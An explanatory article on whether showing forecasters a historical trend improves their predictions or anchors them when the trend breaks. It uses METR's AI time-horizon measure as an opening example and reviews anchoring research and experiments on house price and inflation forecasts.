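# Showing forecasters the historical trend: when it helps and when it anchors them at a trend break

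## What a displayed trend, an anchor and a trend break are

Forecasting surveys, tournaments and expert panels ask people to predict figures such as next year's inflation, the price of a technology in 2030 or the score of the best AI model at the end of December. Organisers often show past data beside the question, as a chart or as a line of text giving the latest figure and its growth rate. For more than forty years, researchers have studied how people use this data, and they still disagree about when it improves forecasts.

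A good example comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), published in March 2025 by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and used the times to estimate the METR time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes at a given success rate, such as 50%. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. If a survey had shown forecasters the latest value and this growth rate, then asked for the value at the end of the year, nine months later, a forecaster who extended the trend would have multiplied the latest value by about 2.4. The true factor was about six, according to one of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January 2026. Growth had sped up to roughly one doubling every three and a half months, so the forecast would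 have been too low by a factor of about two and a half.

A year later, a real panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered a similar question. The panel is a recurring survey of AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a documented record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). Respondents forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's median.

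The experts' and superforecasters' medians imply a doubling about every seven months, which is the old rate. This match doesn't show that the old trend anchored them, because METR's seven-month figure is for the 50% time horizon, not the 80% one. It is also unclear whether the panelists saw the earlier growth, or what they would have forecast without seeing it.

### What a survey page shows

A displayed trend consists of past values of the quantity to be forecast, which the survey shows the forecaster as a chart, a table or a stated growth rate. The baseline value is only the latest figure, given with the question as a starting point, and a page can show it without a trend.

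The Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the Survey of Professional Forecasters, its quarterly panel on the US economy, goes out on the day the government publishes its first estimate of GDP, so every panelist has the latest figure. Panelists may answer in levels or growth rates. Between 1992 and 2024, 70% to 80% of them chose levels for GDP and its price index. The choice may affect which number they anchor on, since the last level is the obvious starting point for a level forecast, while someone forecasting a growth rate probably thinks first of last year's growth.

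The window is the stretch of past data that a chart shows or a statistician fits a line to. More points give a steadier estimate if the old points still describe the present. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, warn that extra history does not always help when earlier trends have changed substantially.

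To extrapolate is to continue the fitted line beyond the last observation. METR's technical paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) does this and calls it "naively extrapolating". The forecast horizon is the time between the last observation and the date in the question, whereas METR's time horizon is a length of task. Mistakes about growth compound as the forecast horizon lengthens. Going from one hour to a month of human work, which METR counts as 167 hours, takes a little over seven doublings. That is about 52 months at seven months per doubling, and about 26 at three and a half.

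Doubling time is the time a quantity growing exponentially takes to double. A constant doubling time looks very different on the two common kinds of chart. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, drawn on a chart 16 centimetres tall:

| Year | Value | Height on a linear scale | Height on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 cm | 0 cm |
| 1 | 2 | 1 cm | 3.2 cm |
| 2 | 4 | 2 cm | 6.4 cm |
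| 3 | 8 | 4 cm | 9.6 cm |
| 4 | 16 | 8 cm | 12.8 cm |
| 5 | 32 | 16 cm | 16 cm |

A linear scale gives equal distances to equal amounts, so the curve stays near the bottom for years and the final year's rise takes up half the chart's height. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so every doubling takes up the same 3.2 centimetres and the series appears as a straight line.

If the doubling time lengthens to two years after year 5, the next two values are about 45 and 64. On the linear chart, the yearly gains are 16, 13 and 19, and a casual reader sees a steep climb continuing. On the logarithmic chart, the slope halves immediately after year 5.

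### Kinds of break

A trend break is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series, after which a line fitted to earlier data no longer describes it. Economists call it a structural break. A regime is the period between two breaks, in which the process producing the data stays the same. The master's thesis *Wisdom of crowds and forecasting time series subject to structural breaks* (Weichselbaumer, 2025) lists political changes, financial crises and natural disasters among the causes of breaks.

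Whether a series has a break depends on the kind of trend you assume. The doubling series above gains a different amount every year, so no straight line on the linear chart fits it for long, but its growth rate has no break until year 5.

The table below uses invented numbers. Each series runs 100, 110, 120, 130 in periods 1 to 4. Without a trend break, it would have continued to 140, 150, 160 and 170.

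| What happens after period 4 | Period 5 | Period 6 | Period 7 | Period 8 | Error of the old line in period 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of level | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 30 |
| Change of slope | 132 | 134 | 136 | 138 | 32 |
| Change of level and slope | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 62 |
| Temporary shock that reverses | 110 | 135 | 160 | 170 | 0 |

How the error develops matters more than its size. After a change of level, the old line is off by 30 every period. After a change of slope, it is off by only 8 at first, which noise could easily hide, but the error grows by 8 each period. A temporary shock is not a trend break, because the old line fits again by period 7. In period 5, though, the temporary shock and the change of level both produce 110, so nobody could tell them apart from the chart alone.

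Statisticians write the changes of level and slope in one equation. The version below comes from Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020), in *Corrigendum to*, their own tutorial:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Here T is time, T₀ is the time of the break, and X is 0 before the break and 1 after it. β₁ is the old slope, β₂ the jump in level and β₃ the change in slope. With T₀ = 4, the row with both changes has β₀ = 90, β₁ = 10, β₂ = −30 and β₃ = −8.

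The original tutorial had T in place of T − T₀ in the last term. That form fits the same numbers equally well, but with β₂ = +2, so a reader would misread a drop of 30 as a small rise. The mistake is easy to make because "the change in level" has a meaning only at a stated date.

Epidemiologists use the term "counterfactual" for the dashed line that continues the old trend past the break. A forecaster extrapolating from the old data would draw the same line. In the tutorial's worked example, Italy banned smoking in public places on 10 January 2005, and hospital admissions for acute coronary events settled about 11% below that line. Lopez Bernal and colleagues modelled this as a change of level because earlier evidence suggested that the acute effects of smoke on the heart fade quickly. They advise analysts to use such knowledge to choose the shape of the break beforehand, rather than pick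 whichever shape fits the data best. Formal tests can also date a break, though mostly after it has happened.

### Anchoring and adjustment

The usual explanation of why people might stay too close to a number they are shown is anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They proposed that people often estimate an unknown quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, typically too little, so different starting points lead to different answers.

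In their best-known demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for groups that started from 10 and 45 for groups that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

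People can produce an anchor themselves. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 among those who saw 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8 and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman thought the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upward, but not nearly enough.

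Anchoring on a displayed trend means giving a number already seen more weight than it deserves as evidence. Last year's value of a series is evidence about next year's, so a forecaster should stay fairly close to it. A number from a wheel of fortune is irrelevant to a question about the United Nations, so any pull towards it is an error. Anchoring on a trend is much harder to establish, because one first needs to know how much weight the evidence deserved.

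*Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) traces the time-series form of the account to work by Hogarth and Makridakis in 1981. In this form, forecasters start from the last data point, or from the long-run mean of the series, and adjust too little for the trend. *Order effects in judgmental forecasting* (Theocharis and Harvey, 2015) describes a more exact rule from earlier experiments, in which forecasters start from the last point and add a proportion of the difference between the last two. In the invented series above, the last two values before the break are 120 and 130. A forecaster who adds 60% of the difference predicts 136 for period 5, where the trend gives 140. People then seem to start each later forecast from the one before. If this forecaster adds 6 every time, the forecast for period 8 is 154, against a trend value of 170. The habit of forecasting less growth or decline than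 the displayed trend implies is called trend damping.

When a series has no trend, the same habit leaves forecasts too near the last point. In an example from Theocharis and Harvey, the last point is 8 above the mean, and half of any deviation carries over to the next period. The best forecasts for the next three periods are 4, 2 and 1 above the mean. Someone who starts from the last point and adjusts too little will forecast higher values.

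Researchers do not agree on what the anchor is. Lawrence and O'Connor, in *Exploring judgemental forecasting* (1992), found that forecasts of trendless series fitted an anchor at the long-run average. Tsaneva-Atanasova, Kusev and colleagues, in *Adaptive Anchoring Model* (2018), describe the usual model of damping as starting from the average of recent values. The literature review in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) also lists an initial prediction or any other salient cue as possible anchors. This is a weakness in the theory, because with so many possible anchors it is easy to find one that fits a given set of forecasts.

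The evidence is weaker for the claim that people adjust too little. Lawrence and O'Connor (1995), in *The anchor and adjustment heuristic in time-series forecasting*, found that people forecasting real series often adjusted too far from the last value. Harvey and Reimers found that people forecast above the trend line when a rising series had a shallow slope or was already slowing, which insufficient adjustment cannot explain. They concluded that people expect things to grow at a typical rate and shift their forecasts of unusual trends towards it.

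The general theory of anchoring is also in doubt. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) proposed that people adjust from an anchor only until they reach a value that seems plausible, which leaves them at the near edge of the plausible range. If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested that prediction in four studies with 898 participants and could not confirm it. In two of the studies, which used a visual scale or a forced choice between two options, the anchoring effect itself disappeared. So anchoring may be real in many settings while the standard explanation for it is wrong, and we can't assume that the effect of a random number carries over unchanged to a chart.

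### Two opposed expectations

Showing forecasters the trend should help, because past values are usually the best evidence available about a quantity. Without them, forecasters have to rely on memory or a vague impression of how quickly the quantity is changing. If the trend continues, a forecaster who knows the growth rate should predict better than one who is guessing at it.

Displaying the trend is also likely to do harm when the trend is about to break. Harvey and Reimers point out that growth limited by some resource follows an S-shaped curve whose early part is indistinguishable from exponential growth, so forecasters can't see the bend coming from the early data. The cleaner the line on the chart, the less reason they have to consider that the process behind it may be about to change. News about policy, supply or technology might have warned them, but the chart doesn't show it.

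Suppose a quantity stands at 100 and has doubled every year, so extrapolating the trend gives 200 for next year. A forecaster predicts 150 without seeing the history and 180 after seeing it. The display has moved the forecast 30 of the 50 points towards the extrapolated value. This fraction, 0.6, is the weight on the trend, which runs from 0 (the display changed nothing) to 1 (the forecaster adopted the extrapolated value).

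If growth continues and the outcome is 200, displaying the trend cuts the error from 50 to 20. If growth slows sharply and the outcome is 130, it raises the error from 20 to 50. If the trend instead breaks upward, as METR's measure did in 2025, and the outcome is 300, the forecast is far too low either way, but displaying the trend cuts the error from 150 to 120.

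## How to test whether a displayed trend helps or anchors

Most forecasts can be close to a displayed trend without anchoring. Forecasters may already know the trend, in which case they would have given the same answers without the chart. For example, many of the AI specialists whose median matched METR's old doubling time had probably seen the measure before the survey. Following the trend may also be sensible, because the best forecast lies close to it when breaks are rare.

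A bad miss at a trend break doesn't prove the display did harm, either. People who never saw the chart may have missed by more, as in the earlier invented case of growth to 300. Even where the chart did make a miss worse, it may have reduced the errors in all the years when the trend held, and an organiser who looks only at breaks won't see that benefit.

To settle either question, the organiser needs a forecast that surveys rarely collect, namely what the same people would have said without the display.

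### The weight the trend gets and the weight it deserves

Call the forecast without the display F₀, the forecast with it F₁, and the extrapolated trend T. The weight on the trend is then

w = (F₁ − F₀) / (T − F₀)

Suppose the trend gives 100, but there is a 20% chance of a break, after which the value will be 200. A forecaster says 150 without the chart and 105 with it. The forecast moved 45 of the 50 points toward the trend, so w is 45/50, or 0.9.

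If the organiser scores forecasts by squared error, the best forecast is the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, which is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120. Moving from 150 to 120 takes a weight of 0.6 on the trend. The anchoring is the extra 0.3 of weight the forecaster gave the trend beyond what the chance of a break justifies.

| Forecast | Squared error if the trend holds (80%) | Squared error if it breaks (20%) | Expected squared error |
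|---|---|---|---|
| 150, without the chart | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 105, with the chart | 25 | 9,025 | 1,825 |
| 120, the best forecast | 400 | 6,400 | 1,600 |

So the forecaster relies too much on the trend but still does better with the chart on average. If the trend breaks, though, the error is 9,025 with the chart and 2,500 without it.

How long the display keeps paying depends on the chance of a break. The forecast of 150 is 50 away from both outcomes, so its expected squared error stays at 2,500 whatever that chance is. The other figures change:

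| Chance of a break | Best forecast | Justified weight | Expected squared error with the chart (105) | Expected squared error of the best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 105 | 0.9 | 475 | 475 |
| 10% | 110 | 0.8 | 925 | 900 |
| 20% | 120 | 0.6 | 1,825 | 1,600 |
| 27.5% | 127.5 | 0.45 | 2,500 | 1,994 |
| 40% | 140 | 0.2 | 3,625 | 2,400 |

The chart helps as long as the chance of a break is below 27.5%. Expected squared error is the variance of the outcomes, which no forecast can reduce, plus the squared distance between the forecast and the average outcome. The chart therefore helps when the average outcome is nearer to 105, the forecast with the chart, than to 150, the forecast without it, which means below 127.5. Equivalently, it helps as long as forecasters give it less than twice the weight they should. A bigger break lowers the break-even chance. If the value after a break were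 300 instead of 200, the chart would stop helping at a chance of about 14%.

In the first row of the second table, a forecast of 105 is exactly right if the chance of a break is 5%, so accusing the forecaster of anchoring means claiming that the chance is higher. In a laboratory, the experimenter can generate the series and fix the chance. In a real survey nobody knows it, but the organiser can ask each forecaster, before showing the chart, how likely a break is and what value would follow. Someone who answers 20% and 200, then forecasts 105, has contradicted their own stated beliefs, whatever the true chance. The questions come before the chart because a smooth chart could lower the stated chance too, though some of that drop would be reasonable, since a long unbroken record is evidence that breaks are rare.

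Whether a forecast counts as too close to the trend also depends on the scoring rule. Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median outcome, which stays at 100 as long as the chance of a break is below 50%. A forecast of 105 is then slightly too far from the trend, and the supposedly ideal 120 does worse, with an expected absolute error of 32 compared with 23 for 105. An organiser has to tell forecasters which kind of error counts before judging their answers.

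Tournament scores are a poor way to find out whether a display helps. In the example, the chart lowers squared error by 2,475 on each question where the trend holds and raises it by 6,525 on each question where it breaks. Over ten independent questions, it lowers total error only if at most two trends break, which happens about 68% of the time. Nearly a third of such tournaments would make a helpful chart look harmful. Recruiting more forecasters doesn't solve this, because they all face the same breaks. A large group answering one question can give a good estimate of the weight forecasters put on the trend, but estimating the chart's benefit takes many questions.

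### Three designs

The simplest test is an information experiment in which a random half of the forecasters see the chart and the rest don't. Apart from chance, any difference between the groups is then the effect of the display. Economists have used this design to study expectations about inflation and house prices. *How to Limit the Spillover from an Inflation Surge to Inflation Expectations?* (Dräger, Lamla and Pfajfar, 2022) reports such a trial with German consumers while inflation was climbing. Information about the rise increased both their short-term and long-term expectations. The trial doesn't show whether they raised them too far, because the right long-term expectation depended on how long the surge would last.

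Comparing group averages can also miss an effect, as Fuster and Zafar (2022) point out in *Survey Experiments on Economic Expectations*. Suppose half the forecasters would say 60 without the chart and half would say 140, and the trend gives 100. If everyone who sees the chart adopts 100, the groups with and without the chart both average 100, and the chart seems to have had no effect even though each person who saw it gave it full weight. Also comparing the spread of answers would reveal the effect.

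Asking the same people before and after they see the chart gets around this problem. Fuster and Zafar set out the regression that economists commonly use. Adapted to a displayed trend, it is

F₁ − F₀ = α + βD(T − F₀) + γ₁D + γ₂(T − F₀) + ε

where D is 1 for people who saw the chart between their two forecasts and 0 for people who simply answered twice, α is a constant and ε is random error. The coefficient β is the weight on the trend. The people who saw nothing are essential, because they revise too. Someone who types 1,500 by mistake and then corrects it to 150 has moved nearly all the way to a trend of 100, and without a control group this would count as a weight of 0.96. The term γ₂ absorbs such corrections.

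A standard benchmark for β assumes that the forecaster's own estimate and the trend have independent, bell-shaped errors. The justified weight on the trend is then the variance of the forecaster's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. If the forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 30 and the trend's errors have a standard deviation of 15, the weight should be 900 / (900 + 225) = 0.8. A high weight is therefore to be expected from people who know little about the subject. The formula suits ordinary noise but works poorly when a break is possible, because the outcomes then fall into two separate clumps. In that case, the calculation with explicit chances is better.

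A weight near zero is hard to interpret because the forecaster may think the past irrelevant, distrust the figures, or have already known them. Fuster and Zafar's way to tell the first explanation from the last is to ask people beforehand what they believe about the quantity in the display. Here that would mean asking forecasters for last year's growth rate before showing it.

The main objection to before-and-after designs is that they invite demand effects, in which participants guess what the researcher expects and act accordingly. Someone who gives a forecast, sees a chart and is then asked the same question again may infer that they should change their answer. They may also feel pressure to keep it so that they look consistent. Many researchers therefore repeat the question weeks or months later, when the wish to please and the influence of a remembered number should have faded. An organiser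 can also combine the before-and-after design with a chart-versus-control comparison, and ask only some people in each group for a first forecast. If the later answers of people who gave a first forecast differ from those of people who did not, asking first has changed the result.

How much demand effects matter depends on the purpose of the test. A tournament organiser who wants accurate forecasts can score them without knowing why people changed them. Demand effects become a problem when someone takes the weight that eager-to-please survey respondents gave the trend and applies it to forecasters competing for prizes.

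The last design gives everyone a baseline value or growth rate but varies which one they get. One group might see last year's growth and another the ten-year average, both true. Since every participant sees a figure, the difference between groups can't come merely from the chart drawing attention to the subject. The design can't show whether a display beats no display unless the organiser adds a group that sees nothing. It also can't prove anchoring when the figures are evidence, because people should respond differently to two true growth rates with different implications for the future. To isolate anchoring, the experimenter has to vary something with no bearing on the answer, such as a number that participants know to be random. Inventing a false history for a real series would also work, but it would deceive participants.

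All of these designs measure groups better than individuals. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues used more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that measures of a person's susceptibility to anchoring are unreliable. A short test meant to screen out anchoring-prone forecasters would therefore exclude people mostly by chance.

### How arbitrary numbers fared in replication

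Many well-known findings in psychology have failed when other laboratories repeated them, which raises the question of whether anchoring holds up. In the first Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated thirteen effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. To test anchoring, they showed participants a number that was clearly too low or too high before asking for each estimate. The four quantities were the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States.

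The effect appeared in all 36 samples and was very large. The gap between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, ranged from 1.17 for the distance question to 2.42 for the births question. At 1.17, if answers follow a bell curve, about 88% of the people who saw the high number would answer above the average of those who saw the low one. The 1995 original averaged 0.93, but it used a different design and calculation, so the comparison doesn't show that the effect has grown.

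The original experiment asked people whether the quantity was larger or smaller than the number. The replication instead told one group that the true value was above a low figure and the other that it was below a high one. This change matters because both statements were true and gave people a little information. The size of the anchoring effect is also consistent with people responding partly sensibly, since they probably know less about daily births than about the distance between two famous cities.

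Anchoring by numbers that merely happen to be nearby has replicated much less well than standard anchoring. In a 2008 experiment with 207 participants, people expected a new phone to make 58% of its sales in the United States when its name was P97, and 52% when it was P17. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 6,826 people and got 49.9% and 49.0%, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The original experimenters had used paper in case the digits on a keyboard interfered, but the 11 replication sites that used paper found no effect either. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a second failure, by Shanks and colleagues in 2020. They found robust standard anchoring but no effect of incidental numbers on price estimates, and suggested that anchoring occurs only when people have to think explicitly about the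 number.

The broadest evidence on anchoring is *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations, and it stayed large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. About 94% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The effect was smaller or absent when the number shown was incidental, random or on a different dimension from the answer, and when participants had incentives.

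A displayed trend has most of the features that go with a strong pull on estimates. It is in the same units as the answer, forecasters study it deliberately, and nobody thinks it is random. Incentives for accuracy, which tournaments offer and many surveys don't, should weaken the pull, although Tversky and Kahneman found no such reduction in their wheel-of-fortune experiment. But an organiser can't use these results to work out how much of the pull would be error, because a trend is also evidence about the answer.

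### When the number is true and relevant

Surveys that randomly assign people to see real statistics come closer to the situation of a forecaster looking at a chart. Lergetporer, Rittmannsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Effects in the Elicitation of Multidimensional Beliefs*, asked 3,942 German adults to estimate public spending in five areas. Random groups first saw one true figure, either 27 billion euros for defence, 95 billion for education or 227 billion for social security. A group that saw no figure greatly underestimated the large items, with average estimates of 25 billion for education and 55 billion for social security.

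Seeing one area's figure moved people's estimates for the other areas towards it. The education figure raised estimates in every area, the social security figure raised them more, and the defence figure lowered them in every area except culture.

Whether this helped depends on the measure of accuracy. More answers fell within a reasonable range of the truth, especially among people who saw the education figure. But the average absolute error rose in both the education and social security groups, because people who corrected their guesses about the large items now overestimated the small ones. People's ranking of the areas hardly changed. An organiser testing a display should therefore choose the measure of accuracy before seeing the results.

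The spillover between areas is also a problem for forecasting surveys, which often put related questions on one page. A baseline value shown for one question could shift the answers to others on the page that are shown without one, so it is safer to randomise the display by page than by question.

Economists have tried to separate the effect of a figure's meaning from anchoring on the number itself by giving one group an unrelated figure. Fuster and Zafar describe a study of inflation expectations by Coibion and colleagues in which this group was told the rate of population growth. It had very little effect on their inflation forecasts, which suggests that people who are shown actual inflation figures in such surveys respond mostly to what the figures mean. They may still give a relevant figure too much weight, since last year's inflation is harder to dismiss than a population statistic.

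Seeing a number can change how sure people are as well as what they expect. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, asked 732 people about past hotel prices in Rome, after a question that mentioned either $134 or $546. The gap between the low and high groups was 2.4 times larger when people gave only an average than when they spread their estimates over a range of prices. But both numbers made the ranges narrower than those of people who had seen no number. If a displayed trend does the same, it could shrink the chance that forecasters give to a break without changing their central forecast, and a test that records only central forecasts would miss this effect.

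## Whether to show the past at all

Few researchers have randomly withheld past data from some forecasters and compared them with others who saw it. Economists ran the largest of these trials, on house prices and inflation, and mostly measured how much the data changed people's forecasts. It is harder to tell whether the forecasts improved, and only some of the trials provide evidence on this.

### Telling people how fast house prices rose

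House prices make a good test because they tend to follow two known patterns. Fast growth in one year usually carries over into the next, which economists call momentum. But several years of fast growth are usually followed by slower growth. So someone who learns that local prices have risen faster than they thought should raise their forecast for next year and, if the fast growth has lasted for years, lower their forecast for the years after that.

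Armona, Fuster and Zafar (2016), in *Home Price Expectations and Behavior*, tested whether people do this, using the New York Fed's survey of American household heads in February 2015. Respondents estimated how much home prices in their zip code had changed over the past year and the past five years, then forecast the change over the next year and the next five. After about 15 minutes of other housing questions, one random group was told the actual change in 2014, another was told the total change from 2010 to 2014, and a control group was told neither. Everyone then forecast again. The analysis covers 1,020 people and excludes those who gave extreme answers.

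Many respondents didn't know the last year's growth. They underestimated it by only 1.4 percentage points on average, but their individual errors had a standard deviation of 7 points. People who saw the true figure raised their one-year forecast by 0.20 points for each point they had underestimated growth, and lowered it by the same amount for each point they had overestimated it.

Suppose someone thinks prices rose 3% last year and expects them to rise 2% next year, then learns that last year's true figure was 6%. On average, they raise their forecast by 0.6 points, to 2.6%. In local price records from 1976 to 2015, an extra point of growth in one year went with 0.53 extra points in the next, which would justify an increase of 1.6 points, to 3.6%. Extending last year's rate would give 6%, so the forecaster has put a weight of 0.15 on the trend, where 0.4 was justified.

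The table sets people's responses beside the historical pattern for each figure and each horizon.

| Figure shown | Forecast | Change in forecast per point of surprise | Change that past prices would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's growth | Next year | +0.20 | +0.53 |
| Last five years' growth | Next year | +0.07 (could be zero) | +0.14 (uncertain) |
| Last year's growth | Years two to five | about +0.05 | about 0 |
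| Last five years' growth | Years two to five | about +0.05 | −0.38 |

People probably underrate momentum itself, because they were just as cautious before they saw any figure for last year's growth. At that stage, respondents who believed prices had risen one point faster than others believed expected only 0.26 points more growth in the year ahead. Distrust of the figure might explain part of the weak response once they saw it.

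After learning the true past growth rate, people adjusted their forecasts for years two to five in the wrong direction. Someone who believed that local prices had risen 5% a year for five years, and then learned that the true rate was 8%, would on average raise the forecast by about 0.15 points a year. Judging by past prices, they should cut it by about 1.1 points.

At the end of a boom, showing people the recent fast growth makes their one-year forecasts worse, because they raise them just before prices slow. But a statistical model that followed the usual momentum would have raised its forecast more than twice as much. People's more cautious response makes their forecasts less accurate in ordinary years, but it limits the error when a boom ends.

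In the longer forecast, the display did little harm, moving the forecast by 0.15 points in the wrong direction. The larger error was that people didn't recognise the five-year figure as a warning and failed to make a justified cut of 1.1 points. Someone who never saw the figure would also fail to make that cut, so hiding the past would do little to protect long forecasts from a housing bust.

Respondents were more likely to extend the growth they had just learned about if they lived where booms reverse most sharply. In areas where the terrain makes it hard to build new homes, an extra point of house price growth over five years was associated with 0.54 points less growth a year later, compared with 0.21 points less elsewhere. But among the small group who owed more than their home was worth, or who had already been through a foreclosure or similar loss, most of those who revised their longer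 forecasts moved them towards a reversal.

The effect on one-year forecasts was almost unchanged when respondents were asked again two months later, so they probably weren't just trying to please the researchers. *Betting on the House* (Bottan and Perez-Truglia, 2020) offers stronger evidence that people believe such figures. In June 2019 the researchers mailed letters to 57,910 American homeowners who had put a home up for sale. Every letter gave the median price of similar local homes. Some letters, chosen at random, also gave either price growth over the past year, the annual growth rate over the past two years, or one of three statistical forecasts for the next year. Chance therefore decided whether an owner got an optimistic or a pessimistic number.

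Owners whose letters showed a figure one point higher were 0.35 percentage points less likely to sell within 12 weeks, as you would expect if they thought they could get a better price by waiting. In a separate survey, 1,404 people saw the same information and raised their one-year forecasts by 0.205 points for each extra point in the figure, almost exactly the response that Armona and colleagues had measured. Bottan and Perez-Truglia calculated that expecting one more point of growth cuts the chance of a sale by 2.63 percentage points, after allowing for unread letters and for people who only partly believed the figure.

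In an illustration for one zip code, prices rose 1.2% over the past year but 3.6% a year over the past two. Based on the measured effects, an owner shown the two-year figure would forecast about half a percentage point more growth than one shown the one-year figure, and would be about 0.8 percentage points less likely to sell.

The experiment tracked sales, not the accuracy of owners' forecasts. Bottan and Perez-Truglia found no statistically significant effect on sale prices, and they warn that this result depends on extra assumptions because only some of the homes sold. The letters also mixed past growth with statistical forecasts, so the experiment only partly tests the effect of showing the past. Still, owners acted on the figures when deciding whether to sell what was probably their largest asset, and politeness towards a researcher can't explain that.

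### Markets made of forecasts

Laboratory experiments let researchers score every forecast. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants forecast a price or an inflation rate over many periods, and a computer calculates the actual value from their forecasts. Participants usually earn more when they are accurate. The researcher decides exactly what appears on the screen.

In Xiao (2024), *Initial anchors and limited information in learning-to-forecast experiments*, some groups saw the full history of the market and others saw only the most recent outcome. Prices behaved the same way in both conditions, and according to the paper's summary, more information didn't improve predictions. Participants mostly used a single rule of thumb, both in markets where a higher expected price raises the actual price, as in a bubble, and in markets where it lowers the price, as when farmers plant more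 of a crop they expect to sell well. Xiao concluded that people disregard most of the information they have and rely on a few recent observations.

Memory may be a simpler explanation for part of this. Participants saw each outcome as it arrived, so those with the limited screen could probably remember the last few. A survey panelist who answers a single question about an unfamiliar series has no earlier outcomes to remember. Xiao's result therefore suggests that regular followers of a series lose little when an organiser hides the older data, but it is much weaker evidence about newcomers.

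Xiao also gave participants an initial anchor, which fixed their first expectations. This is useful to researchers because groups that start from different guesses are hard to compare. But a survey needs care when it covers a quantity that has been measured only once, because the baseline value may fix the first round of forecasts in the same way.

Petersen (2014), in *Forecast Error Information and Heterogeneous Expectations in Learning-to-Forecast Experiments*, tested a different display, which showed people their own forecast errors. Groups of nine people in Montreal forecast inflation and the output gap (the difference between an economy's output and its normal level) in two runs of about 50 periods each. Everyone could open a second screen with the full history. The main screen showed nothing about the past in five sessions, and in the other four it showed the previous period's results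 and the participant's forecast errors.

| Average absolute error, in percentage points | Errors not on main screen | Errors on main screen |
|---|---|---|
| Output gap, first 50 periods | 3.64 | 2.24 |
| Output gap, second 50 periods | 2.96 | 2.36 |
| Inflation, first 50 periods | 1.03 | 0.76 |
| Inflation, second 50 periods | 0.70 | 0.72 |

At first, participants who saw their errors made forecasts closer to the truth than those who didn't, by 38% for output and 26% for inflation. In the second half, the advantage shrank to 20% for output and disappeared for inflation. The groups that didn't see their errors had improved with practice, while those that did had begun to overreact, responding to their last inflation error about 65% more strongly than before.

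Part of the early gain came from the economy itself becoming easier to forecast, because participants who reacted less strongly to their errors produced steadier inflation and output. In the first 50 periods, the standard deviation of the output gap was 2.0 points in the sessions with the display and 3.5 in those without it. In the second 50 periods, it was the same in both. Forecasts in an ordinary survey don't affect the outcome this directly, so an organiser should expect a smaller gain.

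Petersen also suggested that showing a graph of past values beside the answer box could encourage people to chase trends. The experiment couldn't test this, because participants always had to click to see the graphs. They showed little sign of trend-chasing anyway, and in their output forecasts they tended to expect the latest movement to reverse. That was sensible in an economy whose shocks faded and whose equations never changed. Because that economy had no lasting trends or trend breaks, the experiment is evidence about how people handle noise.

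### Withholding the latest inflation figure

The Bank of Italy's quarterly survey collects inflation forecasts from about 1,150 firms. Until 2012, the questionnaire reminded every firm of the latest official inflation rate. Since then, in a randomized trial, about a third of firms have received the questionnaire without the reminder. Firms stay in the same group for years at a time.

Firms reminded of the latest inflation figure give forecasts closer to that figure and to one another. Bartiloro, Bottone and Rosolia, economists at the Bank of Italy, estimated that about half the spread in firms' forecasts comes from not knowing the most recent inflation rate.

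Forecasters can agree and still be wrong, so Natoli and Sonti (2026), in *Overconfident forecasters and the impact of inflation information*, looked at forecast errors. If forecasters use everything they know, their latest revisions shouldn't predict their errors. Suppose the average forecast rises from 1% to 2% and inflation then comes in at 3%. If this keeps happening, firms as a group are reacting too slowly to news. Suppose instead that one manager raises a forecast from 1% to 3% and inflation comes in at 2%. A manager who does this regularly is overreacting, perhaps to something seen in one industry or region.

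Firms without the reminder made both kinds of mistake. Firms with it made both to a lesser extent, and their errors were harder to predict. Natoli and Sonti think that managers put too much confidence in their private information, and that a clear public number leads them to rely on that information less. This is the best evidence here that showing real forecasters a baseline value improves how they use information. It doesn't settle which group came closer to actual inflation, because unpredictable errors can still be large. Much of the sample also covers years of low inflation, when last quarter's figure was probably a good guide to next year's.

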